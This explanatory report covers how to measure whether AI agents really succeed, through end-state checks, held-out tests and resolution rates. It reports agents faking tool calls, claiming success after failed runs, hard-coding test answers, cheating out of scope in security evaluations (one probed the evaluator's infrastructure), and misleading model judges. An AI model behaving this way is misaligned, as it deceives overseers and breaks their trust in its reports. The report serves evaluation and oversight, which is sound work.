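| The agent's claim | Everything | A message that the refund is on its way |
| Its reasoning | Everything | A note that the payment went through |
| Files and tests it wrote | The content, which others can inspect or rerun | A saved receipt |
| Logs made by the harness | Its own actions, but not how the harness records them | The call to the payment service and the reply |
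| State of the outside system | Only what its permitted actions can change | An entry in the payment processor's ledger |
| A later event | Very little | The money on the customer's card statement |

The order assumes ordinary access rights. Harness logs, for example, are good evidence only if the agent cannot write to them. No agent effectively erased evidence from its transcript or other logs in any of METR's 44 incidents. But when OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, Smyth and colleagues report from METR's investigation.

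A database entry can also be the agent's own claim. Advani studied a second benchmark, AppWorld, in which agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they still wrote "success" in 75.8% of their failed runs that had a status. The models were old ones such as GPT-4o, so the percentage may not hold today. But any field an agent fills in belongs in the first row of the table, even if a dashboard reads it from a database.

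Events that happen after the agent finishes a task, such as customer disputes, are the hardest evidence for it to fake, but they don't always show whether it succeeded. A customer may dispute a correct refund or fail to notice that a refund never arrived.

### Asking the agent whether it cheated

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which tested the first two rows of the table. The study draws on cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string, called a flag, in a simulated environment. The model may break into systems, but only within a defined scope and set of rules. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was out of scope or against the rules, and the model took it as a shortcut to the goal. The label does not imply an intent to deceive, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

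AISI used a language model as a monitor to read each run's reasoning and actions and mark any attempt to cheat. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much it missed. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

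| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

When models cheated, they commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

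The rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed attempts. They also have sampling error, about 3 points either way for GPT-5.4 with 475 runs, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. But five models from two developers could reveal only a strong trend.

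The rates also include unsuccessful attempts to cheat, so they do not show how much cheating inflated any success rate. AISI manually reviews transcripts for the capability results it publishes, and to its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat.

When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Often a model admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI accepts that the models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

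Reading the models' reasoning helped only partly. Claude Opus 4.7 decides at each step how much reasoning to write, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87% of cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of the other two OpenAI models. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Reviewers can therefore use reasoning to find problems, but not to confirm that a run was honest.

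### Model judges and the agent's narrative

Many companies use a second model to judge whether a run succeeded. This adds independent evidence only if the judge relies on something other than the agent's own account. To test whether judges rely on that account, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 web-agent runs and left every action and screenshot unchanged. In one run, an agent choosing a check-in date clicked March 31 instead of March 30. The judge marked the run as a failure until the rewritten reasoning stated that the agent had selected March 30.

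Invented progress of this kind raised the share of failures accepted as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points when the judge was GPT-4o or GLM-4.1V. A more confident tone, with no new claims, raised it by 5 to 10 points. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from about 7.5 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Judges with stronger visual reasoning were misled less, and the nine in the study are no longer the newest models, so current judges may be harder to mislead.

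Hiding the agent's account from the judge does not solve the problem by itself. Advani asked five judge models to distinguish false successes from real ones and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed. When Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results, the best judge scored 0.61. Giving judges the full task specification did not help either.

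A simple word-frequency classifier did better. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the classifier lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Because it still depends on the agent's wording, it is better for choosing which runs to check first than for deciding whether they succeeded.

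### An end-state check, step by step

An end-state check compares the state of the outside system after a run with a state the evaluator specified beforehand. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to issue refunds.

1. **Write the check before the run.** A refund counts as a success if, five working days after the request, the payment processor's ledger contains exactly one completed refund for the order, for the amount owed, to the original card. "Exactly one" matters because "at least one" would accept a customer who was paid twice.

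2. **Keep the check from the agent.** The agent needs to know the requirements, including the amount and the card, but not how the shop will verify them. In *CausalGame*, an interface accidentally exposed the name of the hidden scenario. Agents repeated that name in 20% to 62% of trials, depending on the model, and Chen and colleagues found that access to it raised drone survival in those trials by 18.5 points on average.

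3. **Read the state from the system itself.** After the agent stops, a script queries the processor with credentials that the agent does not have. A confirmation number quoted by the agent is not a substitute. Nor is the shop's own refund table if the agent can add a row without moving money. In the processor's ledger, the agent can create the entry only by making the refund.

4. **Store the claim as data.** The shop records what the agent reported next to what the script found, and the script's result decides the outcome. *From Language to Action* (2026) did this with robot agents, comparing the success each model believed it had achieved with the state of the simulated world.

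5. **Publish the share of failed runs reported as successes.** This requires both records from the previous step.

Suppose the shop receives 200 valid refund requests in a month, with these results:

| | Ledger correct | Ledger not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reported a refund | 136 | 34 | 170 |
| Agent reported no refund | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The success rate is 85% by the agent's reports and 70% by the ledger. The agent reported 34 of its 60 failures (57%) as successes, and one in five of its claims of success was false. Of those 34 cases, 15 had no refund in the ledger, 9 had the wrong amount, 4 went to the wrong card and 6 were duplicates. If the check had required at least one correct refund instead of exactly one, the duplicates would have passed and the rate would have been 73%.

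If staff rely on the agent's report, they will also repeat the 4 refunds that the agent made but did not report.

The 57% helps a manager decide how far to trust the agent's reports on similar work that nobody checks. It needs to appear next to the success rate, because an agent that often fails but always admits it would score 0%, the best possible result.

### Forbidden routes and goals that leave no state

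A correct ledger does not show how the agent reached that result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench had counted as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model and the type of task, involved a violation such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. A model judge rated the runs, so the range is only as reliable as that judge, though the judge had the policy, the correct answer and the full transcript. The researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand, and some of the problems they found were faults in the benchmark itself.

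*AutoOntologyBench* (2026) deals with part of this by giving each run two scores. If S is 1 for a correct end state and 0 otherwise, and v is the number of forbidden actions that actually changed the system, then

valid success = S if v = 0, and 0 if v > 0

A forbidden request that the system rejects does not count against the agent. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100, and 14 of the 140 correct refunds went through without it. The success rate is 70% (140 of 200), but the valid success rate, which excludes those 14, is 63% (126 of 200). This score still doesn't count forbidden actions that change nothing, such as reading another customer's records, and finding them requires reviewing the transcript.

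Sometimes the right outcome is that nothing changes. If a customer asks for a refund after the deadline, the ledger should stay the same, but it would also stay the same if the agent crashed at the first step. For these requests the shop needs a second condition, for example that the customer received a refusal with the correct reason.

Advice, research summaries and code reviews may not change anything in a system that an evaluator can check. The evaluator can sometimes create a check by planting something for the agent to find. In the file reviews, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Planted defects show only whether an agent finds defects of that kind, not whether the rest of the review is sound. To judge the rest, the evaluator has to wait for a later event, such as a fault appearing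 in the reviewed code, or have an expert assess the work without seeing the agent's description of it.

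## Test pass rates

If the finished work is a program, an evaluator can test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Passing tests are stronger evidence than the agent's own report, because the program has to produce the right results. But a pass shows only that it did so for those inputs, on that machine. To conclude that the program will work for its users, the evaluator has to assume that the tested inputs resemble the ones users will give it. That assumption is less safe if the agent kept editing the program until those tests passed.

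Suppose an online shop asks an agent for a function that calculates what a customer pays. The specification has two rules. A discount code takes 10% off the price of the goods. Shipping costs $5, but it is free if the goods cost $50 or more after any discount. The agent can see three tests, and the shop hides three others.

The table shows two faulty programs. Program A determines shipping before it applies the discount. Program B stores the answers to the visible tests and returns the undiscounted price for every other order, with no rule for shipping or discounts.

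| Test | Order | Correct total | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | $100 with code | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| Visible | $60, no code | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Visible | $40, no code | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Held-out, one rule | $80 with code | $72 | $72 | $80 (wrong) |
| Held-out, one rule | $30, no code | $35 | $35 | $30 (wrong) |
| Held-out, both rules | $52 with code | $51.80 | $46.80 (wrong) | $52 (wrong) |

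Both programs pass every visible test, but program B fails on new tests of the same kind. Program A passes those too, and fails only when one rule's outcome depends on the other. If the shop installs program A, it will lose $5 on every discounted order between $50 and $55.55.

### Single features and combinations in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around failures like program A's. Its 30 programming tasks range from a reader for a common data format, whose reference solution is about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification, an average of 59 visible tests that each check one feature, and an average of 93 held-out tests that combine those features.

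In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test does all of this in a single query. The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, and a reference solution passes both sets of tests. For each program, the benchmark then calculates

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

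Program A above has a Δ of 100% − 67% = 33 points, and program B has a Δ of 100 points.

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode about 2,000 times in total. Visible pass rates were close to 100% for strong and weak models alike, so they were almost useless for judging which model had written the better program. The held-out pass rates differed widely. Claude Code's gap between the two rates was 43 to 48 points, depending on the method for choosing among successive versions of its program.

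The gap was larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst-case gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and reached 100 on tasks over 25,000 lines. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide into independent parts. Several tasks also have few tests. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves its gap by 9 points. The trend is a good reason to distrust visible pass rates more on big projects, but it can't predict the gap on a particular project.

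The most extreme program came from a task to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers there. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

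### Gaming or incapacity

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that follows the specification would pass both sets. A gap therefore shows that the program is faulty, but not whether the agent gamed the tests, since an agent that honestly tries to build a database and isn't good enough will also leave a gap.

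The gap can be large even when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It passes 90% of the tests that require one feature, but only 0.9³ = 73% of the tests that require three. If the agent then repairs every failure it can see, and the repairs help only with those exact inputs, the visible pass rate rises to 100% and the gap grows to 27 points.

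Much of the evidence in *SpecBench* fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. The most common failure, which they describe as not deliberate, was "feature isolation", where the agent writes separate code for each feature and the parts don't share the information they need. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. Models that scored lower on a general-knowledge exam had larger gaps. Lack of ability is a likelier reason for this than more frequent shortcuts, since there were so few deliberate exploits.

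A third possibility is that the agent could have done better but stopped once the visible tests passed. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding combined tests to the visible set. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently have done better. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

The result hardest to reconcile with gaming comes from a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers used a different test suite, so they could not have fitted it to the benchmark's visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of visible tests but 83.3% of held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The compiler accepted these programs.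 On valid programs, it passed over 97% of the combined tests. Here Δ measured a difference in what the two sets of tests covered.

So Δ is best read as the amount by which the visible rate overstates performance on the held-out tests, whatever the cause. An evaluator can narrow down the cause by also holding back some tests of single features, like the $80 order in the shop example. The gap then splits into two parts:

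Δ = (visible − held-out single) + (held-out single − held-out combined)

If a program passes 98% of the visible tests, 90% of the held-out single-feature tests and 65% of the combined ones, the gap between the visible and combined tests is 33 points. The 8-point drop from visible to held-out single-feature tests comes from fitting the program to tests the agent had seen, and the other 25 points come from the extra difficulty of combining features. Program B's gap is entirely of the first kind, and program A's is entirely of the second. Even a large gap of the first kind doesn't prove gaming, because an agent that works honestly can also miss cases it wasn't shown. Someone has to read the code or the transcript to establish gaming.

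### Checking accepted patches again

The *SpecBench* tasks start almost from nothing, while most paid programming work changes existing software. The best-known benchmark for such work is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before human developers fixed it, then returns a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark runs held-out tests, which the agent has not seen, but some incorrect patches still pass them.

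Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked the accepted patches of three coding tools. For each problem, the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers also ran the project's other test files, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, which lowered the tools' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

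They then compared each accepted patch with the developers' fix. Their software, PatchDiff, looks for functions that the patches affect and uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A different fix can still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 of them (28.6%) certainly wrong. If that share holds for the rest, about 11% of accepted patches are false passes, inflating the tools' success rates by a little over 6 points.

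One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that sometimes rejected ordinary points because a faulty check reported their coordinates as imaginary. The developers fixed the check, while the tool's patch skipped it in the situation where the error had occurred. The error went away and the tests passed, but in that situation the library now accepted points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed the mistake by trying to create such a point.

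### Whether maintainers would accept the work

A patch can fix a bug and still be unfit to use, for example because it is hard to read or lacks documentation. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the official code. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared test results with readiness to merge on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs (margin of error ±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it was.

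The contrast between 38% and zero rests on very few cases, because only 4 of the 15 patches had passed the tests. One of the four had a fault in its core function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one ready, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers spent on a whole task. The agent had done useful work, but a buyer would have been wrong to count any of the four patches as finished.

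In March, METR (2026) published a larger study with real maintainers. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

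METR therefore treats 68% as the highest rate anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 / 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

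The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches equally often whether a person or a model wrote them, which nobody has checked. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR says better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

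METR's difference is much larger than the 6 points that Wang and colleagues estimated, partly because the two studies define success differently. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was badly written. A badly written fix is a false pass if the buyer asked for code ready to merge, but a true success if the buyer only asked for the bug to be gone.

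### Tests that agents can run but not read

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, describe a case where nearly every test passed but what the user had asked for was sometimes missing. At Microsoft, they asked two agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recreate an interactive data table for websites. The agents had to deliver it as a library, which is code that developers can reuse in their own applications. An existing version of the table served as the specification, and 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with it. A library displays nothing on its own, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to use it.

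In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 12 other runs, the agents could run the tests and see the name and result of each one, but not its code. In 11 of those, they ran the tests, and their work passed 221 or 222 each time.

The researchers then checked where the agents had put four of the table's functions, such as sorting and selecting rows. In 7 of the 11 runs, the agent had written at least one of them directly into the demo, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, but reported that it had finished the reusable parts. To confirm the finding, the researchers replaced pieces of library code with code that does nothing. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so they did not depend on the library. In a run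 where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

These passes were gamed as well as false, because the instructions asked for reusable parts and explicitly ruled out "monolithic demos". Ma and colleagues don't regard this as reward hacking, because the tests were sound and the agents never saw the tests' code.

Keeping a test's code secret is therefore not enough. If an agent can run a test as often as it likes and see the result, the test is effectively visible. Access to the tests also helped. In four runs, the Claude agent passed all 222 tests with a working library, more than any agent passed without access to them. The study covered one task, with three runs per combination of agent and instructions, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does support giving agents some tests to work with and measuring the result with different ones.

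### Comparing held-out tests with a model judge

One experiment suggests that held-out tests may add little if a model also reads the code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and let them read and edit the visible tests. They held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. A second model read the problem and the finished program, then judged whether the program was a legitimate attempt. Gabor and colleagues found the judge highly effective and saw only minimal improvement from adding the held-out tests.

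On problems with sound tests, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. But the comparison of judges included only 12 confirmed cases, and only about four were on those problems. The rest were on problems whose tests contained errors or accepted only one of several correct answers, and the GPT-5 judge missed two of these cases. The researchers also did not check every program that all their methods had cleared, so they may have missed other cases.

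The held-out tests flagged 14 programs that had passed all the visible ones. Seven were reward hacks, and three used shortcuts that work for most inputs but not all. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. *EvilGenie* counts these four as false alarms, which is right for a study of gaming. Someone measuring a success rate would count them as correct detections, because the programs did not meet the requirements.

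The experiment also favoured the judge, because contest programs are short enough for a model to read in full. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench problems. The held-out cases came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they could catch stored answers but were unlikely to catch a weakness that the whole pool shared. Three of Claude Code's shortcut programs passed both sets for this reason. An evaluator who can run both should use the judge to look for forbidden methods and the held-out tests to check whether the program works.

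### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail a correct program, which lowers s, the share of true successes that the verifier accepts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

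In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a patch that fixed the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the developers of one project had fixed three faults at once, and the benchmark described only one but tested all three.

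The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. It amounts to 82 of the 138 audited problems, or about 16% of all 500, and nobody audited the other 362. METR's maintainers found fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. With a sample this small, though, the true share could be as high as 19%. A flawed test also lowers an agent's pass rate only if the agent submits a correct solution that the test rejects.

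A flawed test can favour a model that was trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't name, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. Every model OpenAI examined, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

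It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Software and AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The engineers examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious, so there may be more. Some of the flaws make tasks too easy. According to the engineers, the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that checked too little and could accept an incomplete solution.

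The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answers. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

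Agents that write tests make the same kinds of mistakes. In each of the 291 tasks in *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a requirement and a program, and asked them to write checks for the requirement. The researchers ran the checks on a correct program, one that broke the requirement, and at least one other that met it in a different way. No agent wrote checks that judged all of these programs correctly in more than 63% of tasks.

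The agents usually caught the faulty program. Their main weakness was copying details of the program they were shown and then rejecting valid alternatives. When that program was itself faulty, their results fell by another 19 to 31 points. The faulty programs were hard to catch because each had passed its project's own tests, so the agents would probably do better on ordinary bugs. Still, tests that an agent writes by looking at its own program are likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

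### How to write held-out tests

The shop from the start of this section can use these studies to measure its agent's work with tests it can trust. The steps below also work for larger programs.

1. Write the tests from the specification, before anyone sees the agent's program. The author should be able to work out every expected result from the written rules. If two careful readers get different totals for the $52 order, the shop has to clarify the rule before it can write the test. The tests should include inputs that the program ought to reject, such as an expired code, because the supervised compiler failed on exactly that kind of test.

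2. Combine features, starting with those that use the same data. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which is usually too many to test. The discount and the shipping rule both depend on the price, so they belong in one test. A rule about the colour of the receipt can wait. A few held-out tests should still cover single features, so that the shop can split the gap.

3. Have someone other than the agent write the tests. A second agent may help if it sees only the specification. A person should check its expected results, since it may misread an unclear rule in the same way as the first agent.

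4. Run the tests on programs whose quality is already known. A reference solution has to pass, and so do several correct programs written in different ways, such as one that calculates in cents and one that uses other function names. If one of them fails, the test is too strict. Faulty versions, including programs A and B, have to fail at least one test. A reference solution on its own can't reveal a test that demands irrelevant details, because it will have those details.

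5. Test the product that the user asked for. If that is a library, the evaluator should connect it to an application that the agent did not write. Disabling part of the library should then make some tests fail.

6. Run the held-out tests after the agent has finished, and don't tell it the results. If the agent gets another try after learning that it failed the $52 order, that test is no longer held out.

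7. Report both rates with their counts. "Visible 60 of 60, held-out single-feature 27 of 30, held-out combined 24 of 40" tells a buyer much more than "100% of tests passed". An average of the two held-out rates would depend on how many tests of each kind the author happened to write.

8. Retire tests once they are exposed. This includes tests that someone has published and tests whose results developers have used to choose between versions of the pipeline. The shop can move them to the visible set and write new ones. It should run the old and new tests on the same version of the pipeline once, because otherwise a harder set of tests will look like a decline in the agent's work.

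9. Have people review a random share of the programs that passed everything. The reviewers should work from the shop's definition of success and record separately whether the program is wrong or just badly written. They should also check some of the failures for tests that reject correct work.

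## Closure and resolution rates

After a pipeline's work passes its tests, someone usually closes the ticket. An agent with the right permissions can do this at any time with one call to the ticket system, even if the problem isn't resolved. A case is resolved when the customer no longer has the problem or nobody can trigger the defect any more. A closure rate counts closed tickets, so it measures resolution only as accurately as the rule that decides when the pipeline may close a case. In customer support that rule often relies on the customer's silence, and in security repair it often relies on a crash no longer occurring.

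### How Fin counts a resolution

The customer knows best whether a support agent solved the problem, but many customers leave without saying, so vendors need a rule for counting those conversations. Intercom publishes a precise rule for its agent Fin, and the bills it sends businesses depend on that rule.

Fin's pricing page distinguishes two kinds of resolution. A resolution is confirmed if the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". It is assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and 24 hours without a reply is enough to count. Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind, at most once per conversation. In 2026, Intercom narrowed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate but continued to count both kinds in the numerator.

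Parts of the rule protect the buyer. A reply to a greeting does not count as an answer. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never responds, Intercom records no resolution, because Fin has not yet answered. If a customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom deducts the resolution and does not charge for it.

But the rule cannot distinguish a satisfied customer from one who gave up. According to Fin's pricing page, Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who reads the answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Sher describes other borderline cases in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. If a member of staff joins the conversation after Fin has answered, it still counts as resolved unless the customer has asked for more help. A company can also set Fin to collect information from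 customers who ask for a person. If such a customer goes silent without providing the information, the conversation counts as resolved and Intercom charges for it, even though the customer asked for more help.

A pipeline that counts a customer's silence as a resolution can also cause that silence. A long, confusing answer or an extra question before the hand-over to staff will make some customers give up, and the pipeline counts them as resolved, just like customers who got what they needed. A company that keeps whichever settings produce the most resolutions may therefore make its staff harder to reach without intending to.

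In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), an Intercom customer reports that Fin marked 16 of 40 tickets as resolved over four weeks but had not solved 9 of those 16. The post puts Fin's real resolution rate at 12.5%, but its counts leave 7 of 40 tickets, or 17.5%. Intercom replied that it had wrongly said at a recent event that a staff reply after Fin's answer would cancel the charge. The charge actually depends on whether the end customer asks for more help. Because the report covers only 40 tickets from one unhappy customer, it cannot show how common false resolutions are.

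### Customers who return another way

Intercom's deduction applies only if the customer reopens the same conversation. If a customer tries Fin's answer, finds that it doesn't work, and then starts a new chat or phones the company three days later, the original resolution still counts.

In May 2026 a user asked Intercom to report how many customers open a new conversation within a chosen time after Fin, Intercom's AI agent, resolves their previous one (Osmundsen, 2026, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*). Osmundsen argued that a high resolution rate combined with a low recontact rate is much stronger evidence than a high resolution rate alone. Intercom marked the request "Released" on 23 June 2026 but did not describe the new measure there.

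A recontact rate based on Intercom's own records still excludes calls and emails that go to other systems. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked other users whether they had matched those calls and emails against Fin's resolutions. Nobody replied with a measured rate. One user had audited the resolutions at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling, and some of those customers had returned through another channel. Fin's first answer had almost always been good, but the customer had not followed it or had not liked it.

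That audit is reassuring, but it comes from one company, and the user did not explain how the company found customers who had returned elsewhere. Two people in the discussion, including the one who started it, were working on products to check such conversations, so they had an interest in the problem being large. The audit also raises the question of what counts as success. If success means that the customer's problem is gone, a correct answer that the customer ignores is a failure, even if no agent could have prevented it.

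Another participant explained how to measure returns across channels:

1. Export the conversations that Fin resolved, with the customer's email address or account number and the time of the resolution.
2. Export the contacts from every other channel, such as phone and email, with the same details.
3. Put addresses and phone numbers into one format and match the records by customer. A conversation number is no use here, because it changes when the customer switches channel.
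4. Flag every contact within 72 hours of a resolution, then repeat with seven days to see how much the number changes.
5. Read a sample of the flagged contacts to separate customers with the same problem from those with a new one.

If the agent can issue refunds or change subscriptions, the company should add its billing records to the same comparison.

### From 60% closed to 45% lasting

Suppose a company's support agent receives 1,000 conversations in a month and closes 600 of them. The company then counts the customers who return with the same problem within 30 days, through any channel.

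| How the conversation closed | Closed | Customer returned | Customer did not return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| Customer went silent | 450 | 135 | 315 |
| Total | 600 | 150 | 450 |

The closure rate is 60%, or 45% if the 150 customers who returned are not counted as resolved. The company can claim at most 45%, because some of the 315 silent customers who never came back may have given up or found the answer elsewhere. If only confirmed cases with no return count, the rate is 135 in 1,000, or 13.5%. That is probably too strict, since people who get what they need often leave without saying so. But silence is weaker evidence than confirmation, because 30% of the silent customers returned, compared with 10% of those who had confirmed.

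Intercom's rule would give a fourth figure. Suppose 60 of the 150 customers reopened their original conversation and the other 90 phoned, emailed or started a new one. Intercom would deduct only the 60, leaving 540 resolutions, or 54%. At $0.99 each, these would cost the company $534.60, or about $1.19 for each of the 450 resolutions that lasted.

The 30-day window also makes recent closures look better than old ones. Suppose conversations arrive evenly throughout July and the company calculates its rate on the last day. Customers whose conversations closed on 1 July have had 30 days to return, while those whose conversations closed on 30 July have had one day. If returns are spread evenly over the 30 days after closing, only about half of the 150 returns have happened by then, and July's rate appears to be 52.5%. The rate for the most recent month on the company's chart will always be too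 high, even if the agent never changes. In practice many customers probably return within a few days, which would reduce the error but not remove it.

The company can fix this by comparing months at the same age. It can publish a seven-day rate a week after each month ends, and the 30-day rate once the last customers have had their 30 days. Until then, it should label the 30-day figure provisional.

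When a customer returns in August about a conversation that closed in July, the company should subtract that closure from July's total. Subtracting it from August's total overstates the lasting rate whenever the business is growing. Suppose August has 1,500 conversations and 900 closures, and customers return after a quarter of those closures, as in July. The true lasting rate is again 45%, but subtracting July's 150 returns from August's 900 closures leaves 750 out of 1,500, or 50%.

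### When the crash stops

Security teams seem to have firmer evidence than silence. They find many flaws by fuzzing, which uses software to feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one crashes it. The team saves that input and runs it again after the repair. If the program no longer crashes, the flaw appears to be fixed and someone can close the item.

The agent usually receives the crashing input and can run it repeatedly, so rerunning that input to confirm the fix is a single visible test. An agent can pass it by deleting the feature that crashed, or by adding a check just before the crash while the underlying error continues to do damage elsewhere.

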